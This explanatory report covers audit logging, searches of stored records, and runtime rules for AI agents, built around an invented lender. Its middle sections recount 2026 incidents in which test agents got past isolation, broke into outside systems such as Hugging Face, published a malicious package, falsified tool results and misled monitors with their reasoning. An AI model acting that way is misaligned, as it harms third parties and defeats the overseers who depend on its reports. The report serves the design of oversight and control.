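Neither standard is final. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment (the enquiry stage). CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, less than six months before the duties start to apply to the loan agent's category.

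An exceptional measure may speed up prEN 18229-1. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI Act standard can skip its final vote if the enquiry result is positive, and the committee then addresses the comments in the next version. The May 2026 draft may therefore be close to the first version providers use, including any faults that commenters have found. A team adding a log now can reasonably use the draft as a guide, though following it does not yet give a presumption of compliance.

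### Debugging logs and audit evidence

Most running systems already produce some logs, but these may not be enough for an audit. Engineers keep a debugging log to find out why something broke. They record more while investigating a fault, record less when the disk fills up, and may delete everything after two weeks. Many teams also keep traces for only a sample of runs, which is enough to find where a system is slow. At the invented lender, a random 10% sample would leave about 900 of the 1,000 held refusals each month without a trace.

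An auditor needs records that can answer a question about a particular case, or about every case in a period, without anyone having to trust the operator. The records must be complete within a stated scope, protected from tampering by the people whose work they describe, and understandable without help from the engineer who wrote the code. A debugging entry might read "timeout, retry 2, ok". An audit record of the same event would state that the credit bureau did not respond during a particular run, that the agent retried the request, and which report it eventually used.

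Tallam makes the same distinction, rejecting the idea that audit is "logging tagged for compliance" and arguing that records should be designed for the people who will examine them. Naik and colleagues add that raw operating data usually lacks durable storage and any cryptographic check. Both papers promote their own designs, and Naik and colleagues are describing a commercial product that some of them work on. The lender can act on their diagnosis without buying the product, by collecting each event once and sending it to two stores, one that engineers may sample and delete and another that they can't alter.

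The lender must also decide what the agent does when the evidence store is down. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles logging failures, such as the log's memory being full. The lender could let the agent keep reading documents during an outage but hold every letter and database change until recording resumes. That would delay some applicants, but if the agent carried on as normal, the log would have gaps when something had already gone wrong.

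### Making alterations visible

Access rules stop most people from changing a log, but at least one administrator can usually get around them. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each record's fingerprint in the chain depends on the record's content and the previous record's fingerprint.

A toy version computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number in the new record, and keeping the last three digits.

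| Record | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monthly income in euros | 2,800 | 0 × 7 + 2,800 = 2,800 | 800 |
| 2. Credit score | 612 | 800 × 7 + 612 = 6,212 | 212 |
| 3. Reviewer's decision (1 = refuse) | 1 | 212 × 7 + 1 = 1,485 | 485 |

Suppose someone later lowers the credit score to 580 to make the refusal look more justified. The second record now gives 6,180 and a fingerprint of 180, which doesn't match the stored 212. If they replace 212 with 180, the third record gives 1,261 and a fingerprint of 261 instead of 485, so they would have to change that fingerprint and every later one as well.

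A person who controls the whole log can make all those changes, so the lender should send the latest fingerprint each night to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. If the auditor holds 485, a rewritten chain that ends in 261 won't match. The auditor can also detect records deleted from the end of the log. If someone deletes the third record, the first two still form a valid chain, but it ends in 212 instead of 485.

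The toy function is easy to cheat, because a score of 1,612 would also produce 212. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which Naik and colleagues use in their product. Nobody has published a practical way to find a replacement with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Tallam built a test version of the core of his design and found that its tamper evidence worked as intended, but he hasn't yet evaluated the full system with a live agent.

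A hash chain can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. Suppose the agent also requested a second credit report, with a score of 655, through a route that the engineers had missed. The three records would still produce 800, 212 and 485, because the calculation uses only what reached the log. Numbering the records wouldn't help, since the software would number them 1, 2 and 3 with no gap. The lender could discover the omission only by comparing the log with an independent count, such as the number of reports on the credit bureau's invoice. A hash chain also can't detect an error that was in a record from the start, such as a wrong score.

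### How long to keep records, and how much to keep

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records required by financial services law, which may set a longer period.

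Six months is a short time to keep a loan agent's logs, because an applicant who complains in the eighth month would do so after the record had been deleted. If the invented lender deleted every record after six months, then when it replaced its model in March 2028 it would have about 300,000 logged applications for testing the new one instead of a million, and 6,000 reviewed refusals instead of 20,000.

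Keeping everything for years, however, puts privacy at risk. The log contains incomes, debts and bank transactions, and transactions can reveal an illness, a religion or a divorce. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need for their purpose, and only for as long as they need it. A large store of complete records is also attractive to thieves. Employers could also start using the log to monitor reviewers, since it records how long they spend on each case.

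Naik and colleagues don't really resolve this conflict. They want a trace to include the model's written reasoning and the exact context it retrieved, but they also say their product gathers evidence without invading privacy. For a loan agent, that context is the applicant's financial history. Storing only a fingerprint of it may disclose nothing, but an auditor can't use the fingerprint to tell whether the agent misread an irregular income.

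The lender can replace names with codes and keep the key elsewhere, but a few unusual facts together may still identify someone. It has to keep the facts used in the decision. If it deleted employment status to protect applicants, nobody could check whether the agent wrongly refuses the self-employed.

The better compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. The lender could keep the times, versions, rule results and decisions from each run for several years. It could delete the full text after perhaps a year, except for cases under complaint, reviewed refusals and a random sample for later testing. VDE describes a similar principle in the ISO/IEC draft, which says that only logs required by regulation or law should stay in long-term storage. An organisation must also have rules on who may read, write or delete them. Outsiders with access must be able to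 store the data securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

Encryption lets the lender delete an applicant's details without removing a record from the hash chain, where a missing record would look like tampering. The lender encrypts each applicant's details with a separate key and calculates the fingerprints from the encrypted text. To delete the details, it destroys every copy of the key. Nobody can then read them, but the encrypted text stays in place and the chain still passes verification. Engineers need to build this in from the log's first day, because re-encrypting old records would change their fingerprints.

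### The months before the log

Nothing the lender adds on 1 July 2026 will show how the agent decided the 300,000 applications it handled from January to June. Some facts survive in other records. The original forms may still be on file, the credit bureau may have its own list of requests, and the model supplier's invoices show roughly how many times the agent called the model. If the engineers kept old versions of the agent's instructions, they can work out which were in force on a given day.

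The rest is lost unless someone else kept it: the credit report as it stood that morning, the tools' replies, the model's intermediate output, and any sign of whether staff intervened. Rerunning the old applications doesn't recover it, because the supplier may have withdrawn the model, and even the same model can answer the same input differently. If an applicant refused in March is refused again in all ten reruns, that is fair evidence that the agent tends to refuse such cases, but it doesn't show what happened in March. Asking the model to explain its old decision doesn't recover the record either, because the model would generate a new explanation.

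A reconstruction can still be useful, for instance to find applicants whose cases deserve another review. The lender should store it separately, record when it was made and the source of each fact, and never insert it into the log under the old dates. An outside party that has held the nightly fingerprints since July can confirm that the July records existed in July, but nobody can give similar assurance for a record of a January decision that the lender wrote in August.

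The switch-over leaves a smaller gap. An application that arrived on 29 June and received its answer on 2 July has only its later events in the log. Unless the lender marks such cases, an auditor who samples the first week may mistake them for failures of the new control.

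## Searching stored records for misbehaviour

Nobody can read everything an agent does in 50,000 applications a month, so someone has to search the log, usually with software, and decide what the results mean. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both searched stored records of their own models' behaviour and published what they found. The incidents happened in tests and training rather than in products customers were using, but both companies had problems with their searches that the invented lender would also have.

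### Anthropic's review of its tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar in cybersecurity tests, which ask a model to find hidden information on a fictional network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

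Claude was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which was built by an outside firm, Irregular, had left the connection open. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* because the models had not "escaped". The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, so the incidents don't show how often Claude would do such things for ordinary customers.

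The first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In a fuller assessment published in September, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff came across the missed set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. When they scanned it, they found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This incident dated from January, whereas the July announcement had dated the earliest incidents to April.

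Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It lists their sources as its own team of simulated attackers, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, logs of agents working for other agents, "and more". It doesn't describe them as customer traffic. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

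Anthropic also changed its mind about what the transcripts meant. In July it judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, largely because the models repeatedly described the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. It later tested the model's written reasoning from the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the tool results from that run one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in its reasoning only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and says it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's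 statements.

The same reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer. When Anthropic tested its new monitors for stored transcripts, they caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A reviewer that also checks the model's account against tool results and network records would have a better chance of catching it.

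The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* draws attention to the cost of searching stored records. Few developers could afford a search on this scale. Companies have to report serious incidents only once they know of them, so a company that doesn't search will have less to report. Regulators and customers therefore can't treat a short list of incidents as a sign of good behaviour.

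### Staged screening and the choice of what to search

Anthropic's wide scan is an example of staged screening. A cheap test checks every record and discards most of them, a more expensive test examines the rest, and people read the few that remain. The first stage passed on only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. At a hypothetical price of one cent per transcript for a model's review, reviewing all of them would cost $4.8 million, and reviewing only those passed on would cost $92,000.

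A search with several stages misses a bad case if any stage discards it. If the first stage passes on 95% of bad cases and the second recognises 90% of those, the search finds 85.5% of all bad cases. Improving the second stage won't recover anything the first discarded, so the first stage should err towards passing records on, even if many of them are harmless.

Before either stage, someone decides which records to search, and a mistake there can do more harm than an inaccurate test. In July, Anthropic searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents had happened because people were wrong about which environments had internet access, so the choice of runs relied on information that had already proved unreliable. The search left out the transcript of the January incident, so even a perfect test would have missed it.

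Suppose the lender's agent uses the wrong person's credit report in 20 of one month's 50,000 applications. Ten of those 20 are among the 4,000 applications from brokers, which the log doesn't record. An error-free search of the log would find only ten bad cases, while a search that covered all 50,000 applications but missed one bad case in ten would find 18.

The definition of misbehaviour also limits what a search can find. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident primarily as a security problem. It has since identified behaviour that traditional security categories don't cover, including what it calls "agent spam", in which agents post unwanted material on other people's websites. Someone searching only for break-ins could miss this. Anthropic's wide scan began with signs of internet access, so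 it wasn't designed to find misbehaviour that left none.

A search can also find nothing because the events were never logged. A fault at OpenAI left some of the audit logs it provides to customers missing events such as changes to user accounts and access keys. OpenAI now watches for unexpected drops in the number of events of each type, and is adding a second source from which it can recover data. The lender can make a similar check before any search by counting each day's events by type. A day with 1,600 applications and no credit reports points to a fault in the log.

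### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the lender now logs all 50,000 applications, and its search catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong credit report | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Right credit report | 500 | 49,480 | 49,980 |
| Total | 518 | 49,482 | 50,000 |

Only 18 of the 518 flags (3.5%) are real, although the search classifies 99% of applications correctly. False alarms outnumber real cases because there are about 2,500 good applications for every bad one. Catching all 20 bad cases would raise the share of real flags to only 3.8%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 6.7%.

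The search is still well worth running. To find 18 bad cases by reading applications at random, staff would have to read about 45,000. At ten minutes each, the 518 flagged applications take 86 hours to read, roughly half a month's work for one person. A second automated stage could reduce that. If it kept 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, a person would have about 27 applications to read, including 17 real cases. The lender would miss one more bad case but save about 80 hours of reading.

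Reviewers can also make mistakes. Someone who sees 28 false alarms for every real case may start to dismiss flags out of habit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The lender could require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck a random sample.

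### Warnings that OpenAI had before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI staff received several warnings before the worst of the damage. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. The agents in the test were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but agents found ways to get both, and used an internal software service as a shared message board. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes these events in its technical report on the incident.

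| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
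| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated, and on 20 July connected its agents to the Hugging Face incident |

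These signals are easier to recognise in hindsight, and OpenAI's staff presumably saw many other alerts that led nowhere. The handling of the 27 June alert is harder to excuse on those grounds, because the responders correctly identified both the agents and the message board but misjudged how serious their findings were.

The connection on 20 July came from comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The lender could similarly compare its log with the credit bureau's when an applicant disputes a report.

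OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running then. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would work in the next incident. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, for its retrospective analysis, it used hindsight from the investigation to make the monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the monitor should do well on this case. An earlier alert would also have needed a better response than the one in June. Under OpenAI's new procedure, teams that receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

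### What the outside investigators could establish

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test, whereas METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked.

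OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could show how the attack unfolded, but it favoured agents that took part, so it was poor evidence of what all the agents on the message board were doing. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple text search for use of the board, and METR substantially revised its report.

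OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the activity in May and the later compromise of its own infrastructure. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response, and whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The researchers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and the main model was unavailable for experiments.

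The records also had defects that more time would not have fixed. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified parts of the tool results, apparently as small experiments. METR found these with an automated search that missed several cases the researchers already knew about, so the true share is probably higher. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights to a system that held it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages, but cannot rule it out.

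The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR says it might not have noticed if they had lied. The researchers spot-checked what they could. The messages and the transcripts are separate records that largely agree, so the broad account is well supported, but individual anecdotes and percentages are less certain.

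### OpenAI's wider review

OpenAI has continued searching its records of past training and testing. By August it had studied "millions of model rollouts", or individual runs. In September it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company had notified dozens of outside parties by late September. It began with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, made an online service less available or otherwise harmed a third party's site. It also found that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The company said the review was still going on and would need significant time and resources, so the final number of parties notified may be much larger.

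Outsiders have also found cases. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers discovered OpenAI agents exchanging messages on a public German wiki, and that the company had apparently not disclosed this. The Next Web mentions researchers' reports of at least ten undisclosed sites. OpenAI may have known about such cases without making them public. The activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that staff had probably found it and shut the agents down. If so, a more accurate search would not have led the company to disclose the case.

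A company may also learn from another organisation's incident where to search its own records. OpenAI has described a separate test at Irregular in which a misconfiguration let one of OpenAI's models reach a real website, and Irregular has reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. Any developer that had used the environment then had a reason to search the records of its own runs there, even if it had believed that its models had no internet access.

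The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run classifiers over training data to determine how often similar incidents occurred. That would address whether there was a broader pattern, a question METR's own investigation left open.

### Estimating what a search missed

The lender can test its search on records it knows contain errors. Staff could copy 100 logged applications, replace the credit report in each copy with another person's, and mix the copies into the records they search. If the search flags 90 of them, it probably catches about 90% of errors of that kind. It may do worse on real errors, which can be subtler than the ones staff think to invent. Staff must identify the copies in a separate list so that nobody later mistakes them for real decisions.

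Anthropic's wide scan passed a small test of this type when it found all four known incidents again. But a search with only a 47% chance of catching each case would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result can't rule out that the scan misses half of all comparable cases. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, because Anthropic had already studied them when it ran the scan.

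Another method is to read a random sample of the records that the search did not flag. If *n* randomly chosen records contain no bad cases, the true rate among unflagged records is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. (The chance of drawing no bad cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.) If the lender reads 300 of its 49,482 unflagged applications and finds nothing wrong, the rate of missed cases could still be as high as 1%, or about 495 applications, when the true number is two. To show that it had missed fewer than ten, the lender would have to read nearly 15,000. Random sampling works well for detecting a search that has failed badly, but it can't confirm that only a few cases remain. The lender would learn more by also reading the applications that came closest to being flagged.

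Two separate searches can give a better estimate. Suppose the automated search finds 18 bad cases, and staff who investigate applicants' complaints find ten, nine of which the search had also found. This suggests that the automated search catches 90% of all bad cases, so the estimated total is 18 divided by 0.9, or 20. The two searches together found 19 different cases, so about one has yet to be found.

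This calculation assumes that the second search is no more likely to find a case the first search found than a case the first search missed. If applicants complain mainly about glaring errors, which the software also catches easily, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of missed cases too low. Running two similar models over the same transcripts has the same weakness, because an argument in a transcript that misleads one model may also mislead the other.

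None of these methods detects missing records, which requires an independent source such as the credit bureau's invoice. METR randomly chose 100 messages from the message board and searched its transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the activity.

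The lender could draw 100 decisions at random from its loan database and look for each one in the log. With the original log, which left out the brokers' applications, about eight would be missing, and staff could see that all of them had come through brokers. They could then search the brokers' applications, using the credit bureau's records and the original forms, before reporting a total.

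## Automatic rules that block, hold or route actions

By the time the invented lender searches its log and finds a refusal based on the wrong person's credit report, the applicant already has the letter. A runtime rule acts before the letter goes out. The rule runs in ordinary software between the model and its tools, so the lender can add one to an agent already in use without retraining the model.

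Adding an instruction to the agent's prompt is easier than setting an automatic rule, but weaker. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) that a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't stop it if the agent proposes it anyway.

### One refusal, step by step

Suppose the loan agent scores each application from 0 to 100 and approves those that score 60 or more. The lender's rule holds any refusal of an application that scored 57 to 59, and the agent has just decided to refuse one that scored 58.

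The agent can't write to the loan database itself. It produces a structured request that names a tool, the application number and the decision "refuse". The rule engine intercepts this request at the tool interface, before the tool runs. It reads the decision from the request and the score from the application's record. The case meets both conditions, so the engine puts it in a reviewer's queue instead of running the tool. It also returns a "pending" status to the agent, so that the agent doesn't try again, and logs what it did. If the score had been 41, the tool would have run at once and the letter would have followed.

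None of these steps requires a model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested similar rules on simulated airline customer service, where the tools carried out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbade it. Each rule was a small function that read the proposed request and the current database and returned "allow" or "reject". With four such rules, the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the test found almost the same gain. In a retail test whose tools already rejected many forbidden requests, the rules did not help. The lender should therefore check what its loan database already rejects before writing a rule.

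A rule's reliability depends on the facts it uses. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. A rule that checked the booking record led to the correct outcome in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without it. The lender's hold is less reliable because its main fact, the score, comes from the agent. If the agent misreads a self-employed applicant's income and gives a score of 31 instead of 64, the rule treats the case as a clear refusal and lets it through. To catch mistakes like this, the lender needs a rule based on independent facts, such as one that holds any refusal in which the agent's income figure differs by more than 20% from the applicant's tax return.

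### Checking before or after the action

Only a check made before an action can prevent it, so Kaptein and colleagues treat later checking as a fallback for organisations that don't control the software running the agent, such as customers of a service that provides logs but no way to intercept actions. Some rules can run even earlier, at startup, when software can compare the agent's instructions and tools with the version the lender approved and refuse to start the agent if they differ.

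Checking actions before they run adds a delay that depends on the method. The core of Tallam's rule engine decides in under ten microseconds. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a far slower system that uses a model to judge coding agents' critical operations. It reports that the system increased the average task's time from 60 to 108 seconds and its cost by 38%.

DeBardeleben argues that trust in an agent should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. The same test helps decide when to check the agent's work. For example, a lender can review an agent's internal notes once a week because staff can correct them, but it has to hold a letter before it goes out because a sent letter is harder to undo.

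### Rules about a sequence of actions

Some violations are visible only in a sequence of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send email outside the company, but sending an email after reading the database may leak data. Ordinary permissions can't distinguish this from harmless use because they don't depend on what the agent did earlier.

Kaptein and colleagues write each policy as a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. A permission is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The software usually doesn't need to reread the whole path each time, because it can keep a few running values, such as the most sensitive data read so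 far and whether a person has given approval.

The lender could use a sequence rule against the wrong-credit-report error. The rule would allow a refusal only if the agent had fetched a credit report earlier in the same run and the report's identifier matched the applicant. Fetching the report and refusing the loan each look normal separately, so the rule has to compare the report's identifier with the applicant to detect the mistake.

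The paper by Kaptein and colleagues proposes a design but reports no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with a company developing such a product. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) turned written policies into logical formulas and tested their enforcement. One formula allows a booking to be cancelled only after a check that none of its flights has been flown. Before each tool call, a monitor tests whether the call would break a formula. In 207 tasks with each of four models, no run broke a rule, while the best competing system kept at most 93% of tasks free of violations.

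The agent in this system also writes a plan, which software verifies in advance. With the plan but without the monitor, 20% of airline tasks still contained a violation with GPT-5.4 mini and 42% with Gemini 3 Flash, so the perfect score depended on blocking. The score is also partly circular because the researchers counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforced. They took a few hours to write and check the 24 to 41 formulas for each set of tasks, and corrected some of them while auditing the results.

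Blocking an action can't make a later one happen. He and colleagues give the example of an agent that must read a file back after writing it. A monitor can refuse the write but can't force the agent to read the file. Similarly, the lender's hold keeps the letter back until a person decides, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does, so the lender also needs a timer that alerts a manager when a case has waited, say, five days.

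### Which norms a rule can enforce

Koch breaks his test for a runtime rule into six criteria. The table applies them to two norms the lender might adopt.

| Criterion | "A person decides every borderline refusal before it goes out" | "Refusals are fair to self-employed applicants" |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention has to come before the action | Yes, the applicant may lose a purchase | Partly, since unfairness often shows only across many cases |
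| Software can observe the facts | Yes, the score and the decision | No, it would need to know the right decision |
| The rule is crisp | Yes, a score of 57 to 59 | No, "fair" has several meanings |
| Little judgement is needed | Yes, once the lender has set the range | No |
| The harm is hard to undo | Yes, nobody can recall the letter | Partly, since the lender can reopen cases |
| The evidence is clear | Yes, the log shows each hold and release | No, people can dispute the statistics |

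Only the first norm suits a runtime rule. Koch presents the criteria as rules of thumb and has not tested them. The criteria can also make a norm look more enforceable than it is. For example, the lender made "borderline" precise by replacing its original meaning, "doubtful", with a range of scores, which leaves out the doubtful cases that the agent scored badly.

Many written norms have no matching built-in control. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules retrieved matched a control built into the product, depending on how strictly a match was defined. For example, a built-in control can block the command that publishes a software package, but it can't apply the rule "publish only when cutting a release" because it can't detect whether a release is under way. Custom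 code could enforce some of the unmatched rules, so these figures don't measure how many norms are enforceable, but they suggest that an organisation using only its product's settings will enforce few of its written rules.

When a model translates policies into formal rules, the translations still need to be checked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations had the right meaning.

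### Permissions, classifiers, limits and stops

A hold is one of several automatic controls the lender could add.

| Control | At the invented lender | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can propose decisions but has no password for the mail server | Letters that the agent sends directly | Wrong decisions within its permissions |
| Content classifier | A model checks each letter for another applicant's details | Many leaks that no fixed pattern describes | Whatever the model misjudges |
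| Rate or spending limit | The agent pauses after 50 refusals in an hour | A fault that spreads through thousands of cases | The first 50 |
| Stop function | A manager can halt every run | Further actions | Actions already taken |

Permissions give the firmest protection, but they are hard to narrow on a running system because nobody may know which ones it needs. The lender can check a few months of its event log to see which permissions the agent uses, then remove the rest, except any needed for rare tasks. Tallam also describes narrowing permissions for part of a run. For example, an agent that has read a confidential file could lose the right to send anything outside until the session ends.

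The limit in the table contains the damage from a fault. The agent handles about 70 applications an hour if they arrive evenly. If a fault made it refuse every application, it would reach the limit after about 43 minutes, instead of sending roughly 1,700 refusals by the end of the day. The lender has to set the limit above its normal peaks, or the limit will keep interrupting ordinary work.

A stop function needs a defined stopping point. If a manager halts an agent after it records a refusal in the database but before it sends the letter, the applicant is not told of the decision. A safer design blocks new actions at the tool interface and lists every unfinished case for staff to complete.

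Classifiers are the hardest of these controls to assess, because their error rates depend heavily on the test. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate model judges actions that simpler rules don't settle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews what the first one flagged. The second check reduced the share of 10,000 ordinary tool calls that were wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But among 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

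Later tests gave very different results. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested actions outside the scope the user had authorised. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of them, Qwen Code's 80% and OpenAI Codex's 93%.

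The main reason is that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke unstated limits, such as one allowing the agent to delete only the user's own files. When the researchers added these limits to the requests, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the 132 actions and blocked fewer legitimate actions. The added limits came from the test's own answer key, so a real organisation may do worse. Even so, writing down exactly who may receive applicants' data would probably help the lender more than buying a stronger classifier, since stronger models didn't consistently reduce the errors in the study.

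The programmer Simon Willison wrote in March 2026 that he trusts fixed restrictions on files and network connections far more than AI-based protection, whose results can vary. The measurements support his view where the lender can set the limits in advance. But a network restriction can't detect whether a letter to an approved address contains the wrong person's debts, so a classifier may still be worth adding behind the fixed limits.

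### When the rule engine fails

If the rule engine crashes, the system can block the actions the engine would have checked (fail closed) or let them through (fail open). Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the control. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open in their experiment so that bugs in their rules would not block legitimate actions.

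The lender can choose separately for each action whether the engine fails open or closed. Suppose it refuses 20,000 applications a month and the engine is down for four hours. If the engine fails open, about six borderline refusals go out without review. If it fails closed for refusals only, about 110 applicants wait up to four hours longer for their refusals, while approvals continue. Refusals should wait, because the delay does little harm and the lender cannot take back a letter it has sent.

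Partial failures are easier to overlook. If a software update leaves the score field empty, a test for "57 to 59" returns false and every refusal goes out, including borderline ones. The rule should treat a missing score as a reason to hold. Some systems also fail open by allowing an action after repeated rejections. In an experiment in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the agent's last proposal went ahead after three rejections in a row. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the supervised runs, but in a real system it would reward persistence. Claude Code instead returns to asking the user after three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session.

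Failing closed, or blocking an action when a check gives no answer, can also make a broken control look effective. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the number of forbidden actions it approved fell from ten of 24 to one. But the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second check, and Claude Code counts a missing answer as a block. In another set of tests, the number of wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. An auditor should therefore ask how many blocks came from errors rather than decisions.

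### The cost of false blocks

Rules in the same set can differ widely in accuracy. In the airline experiment, the cancellation rule blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while a baggage rule blocked 42, 40 of them wrongly. An average over all the rules would have hidden the bad one. Broad rules can also flag too much harmless activity. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, the lender would interrupt more than 14,000 good applications a month.

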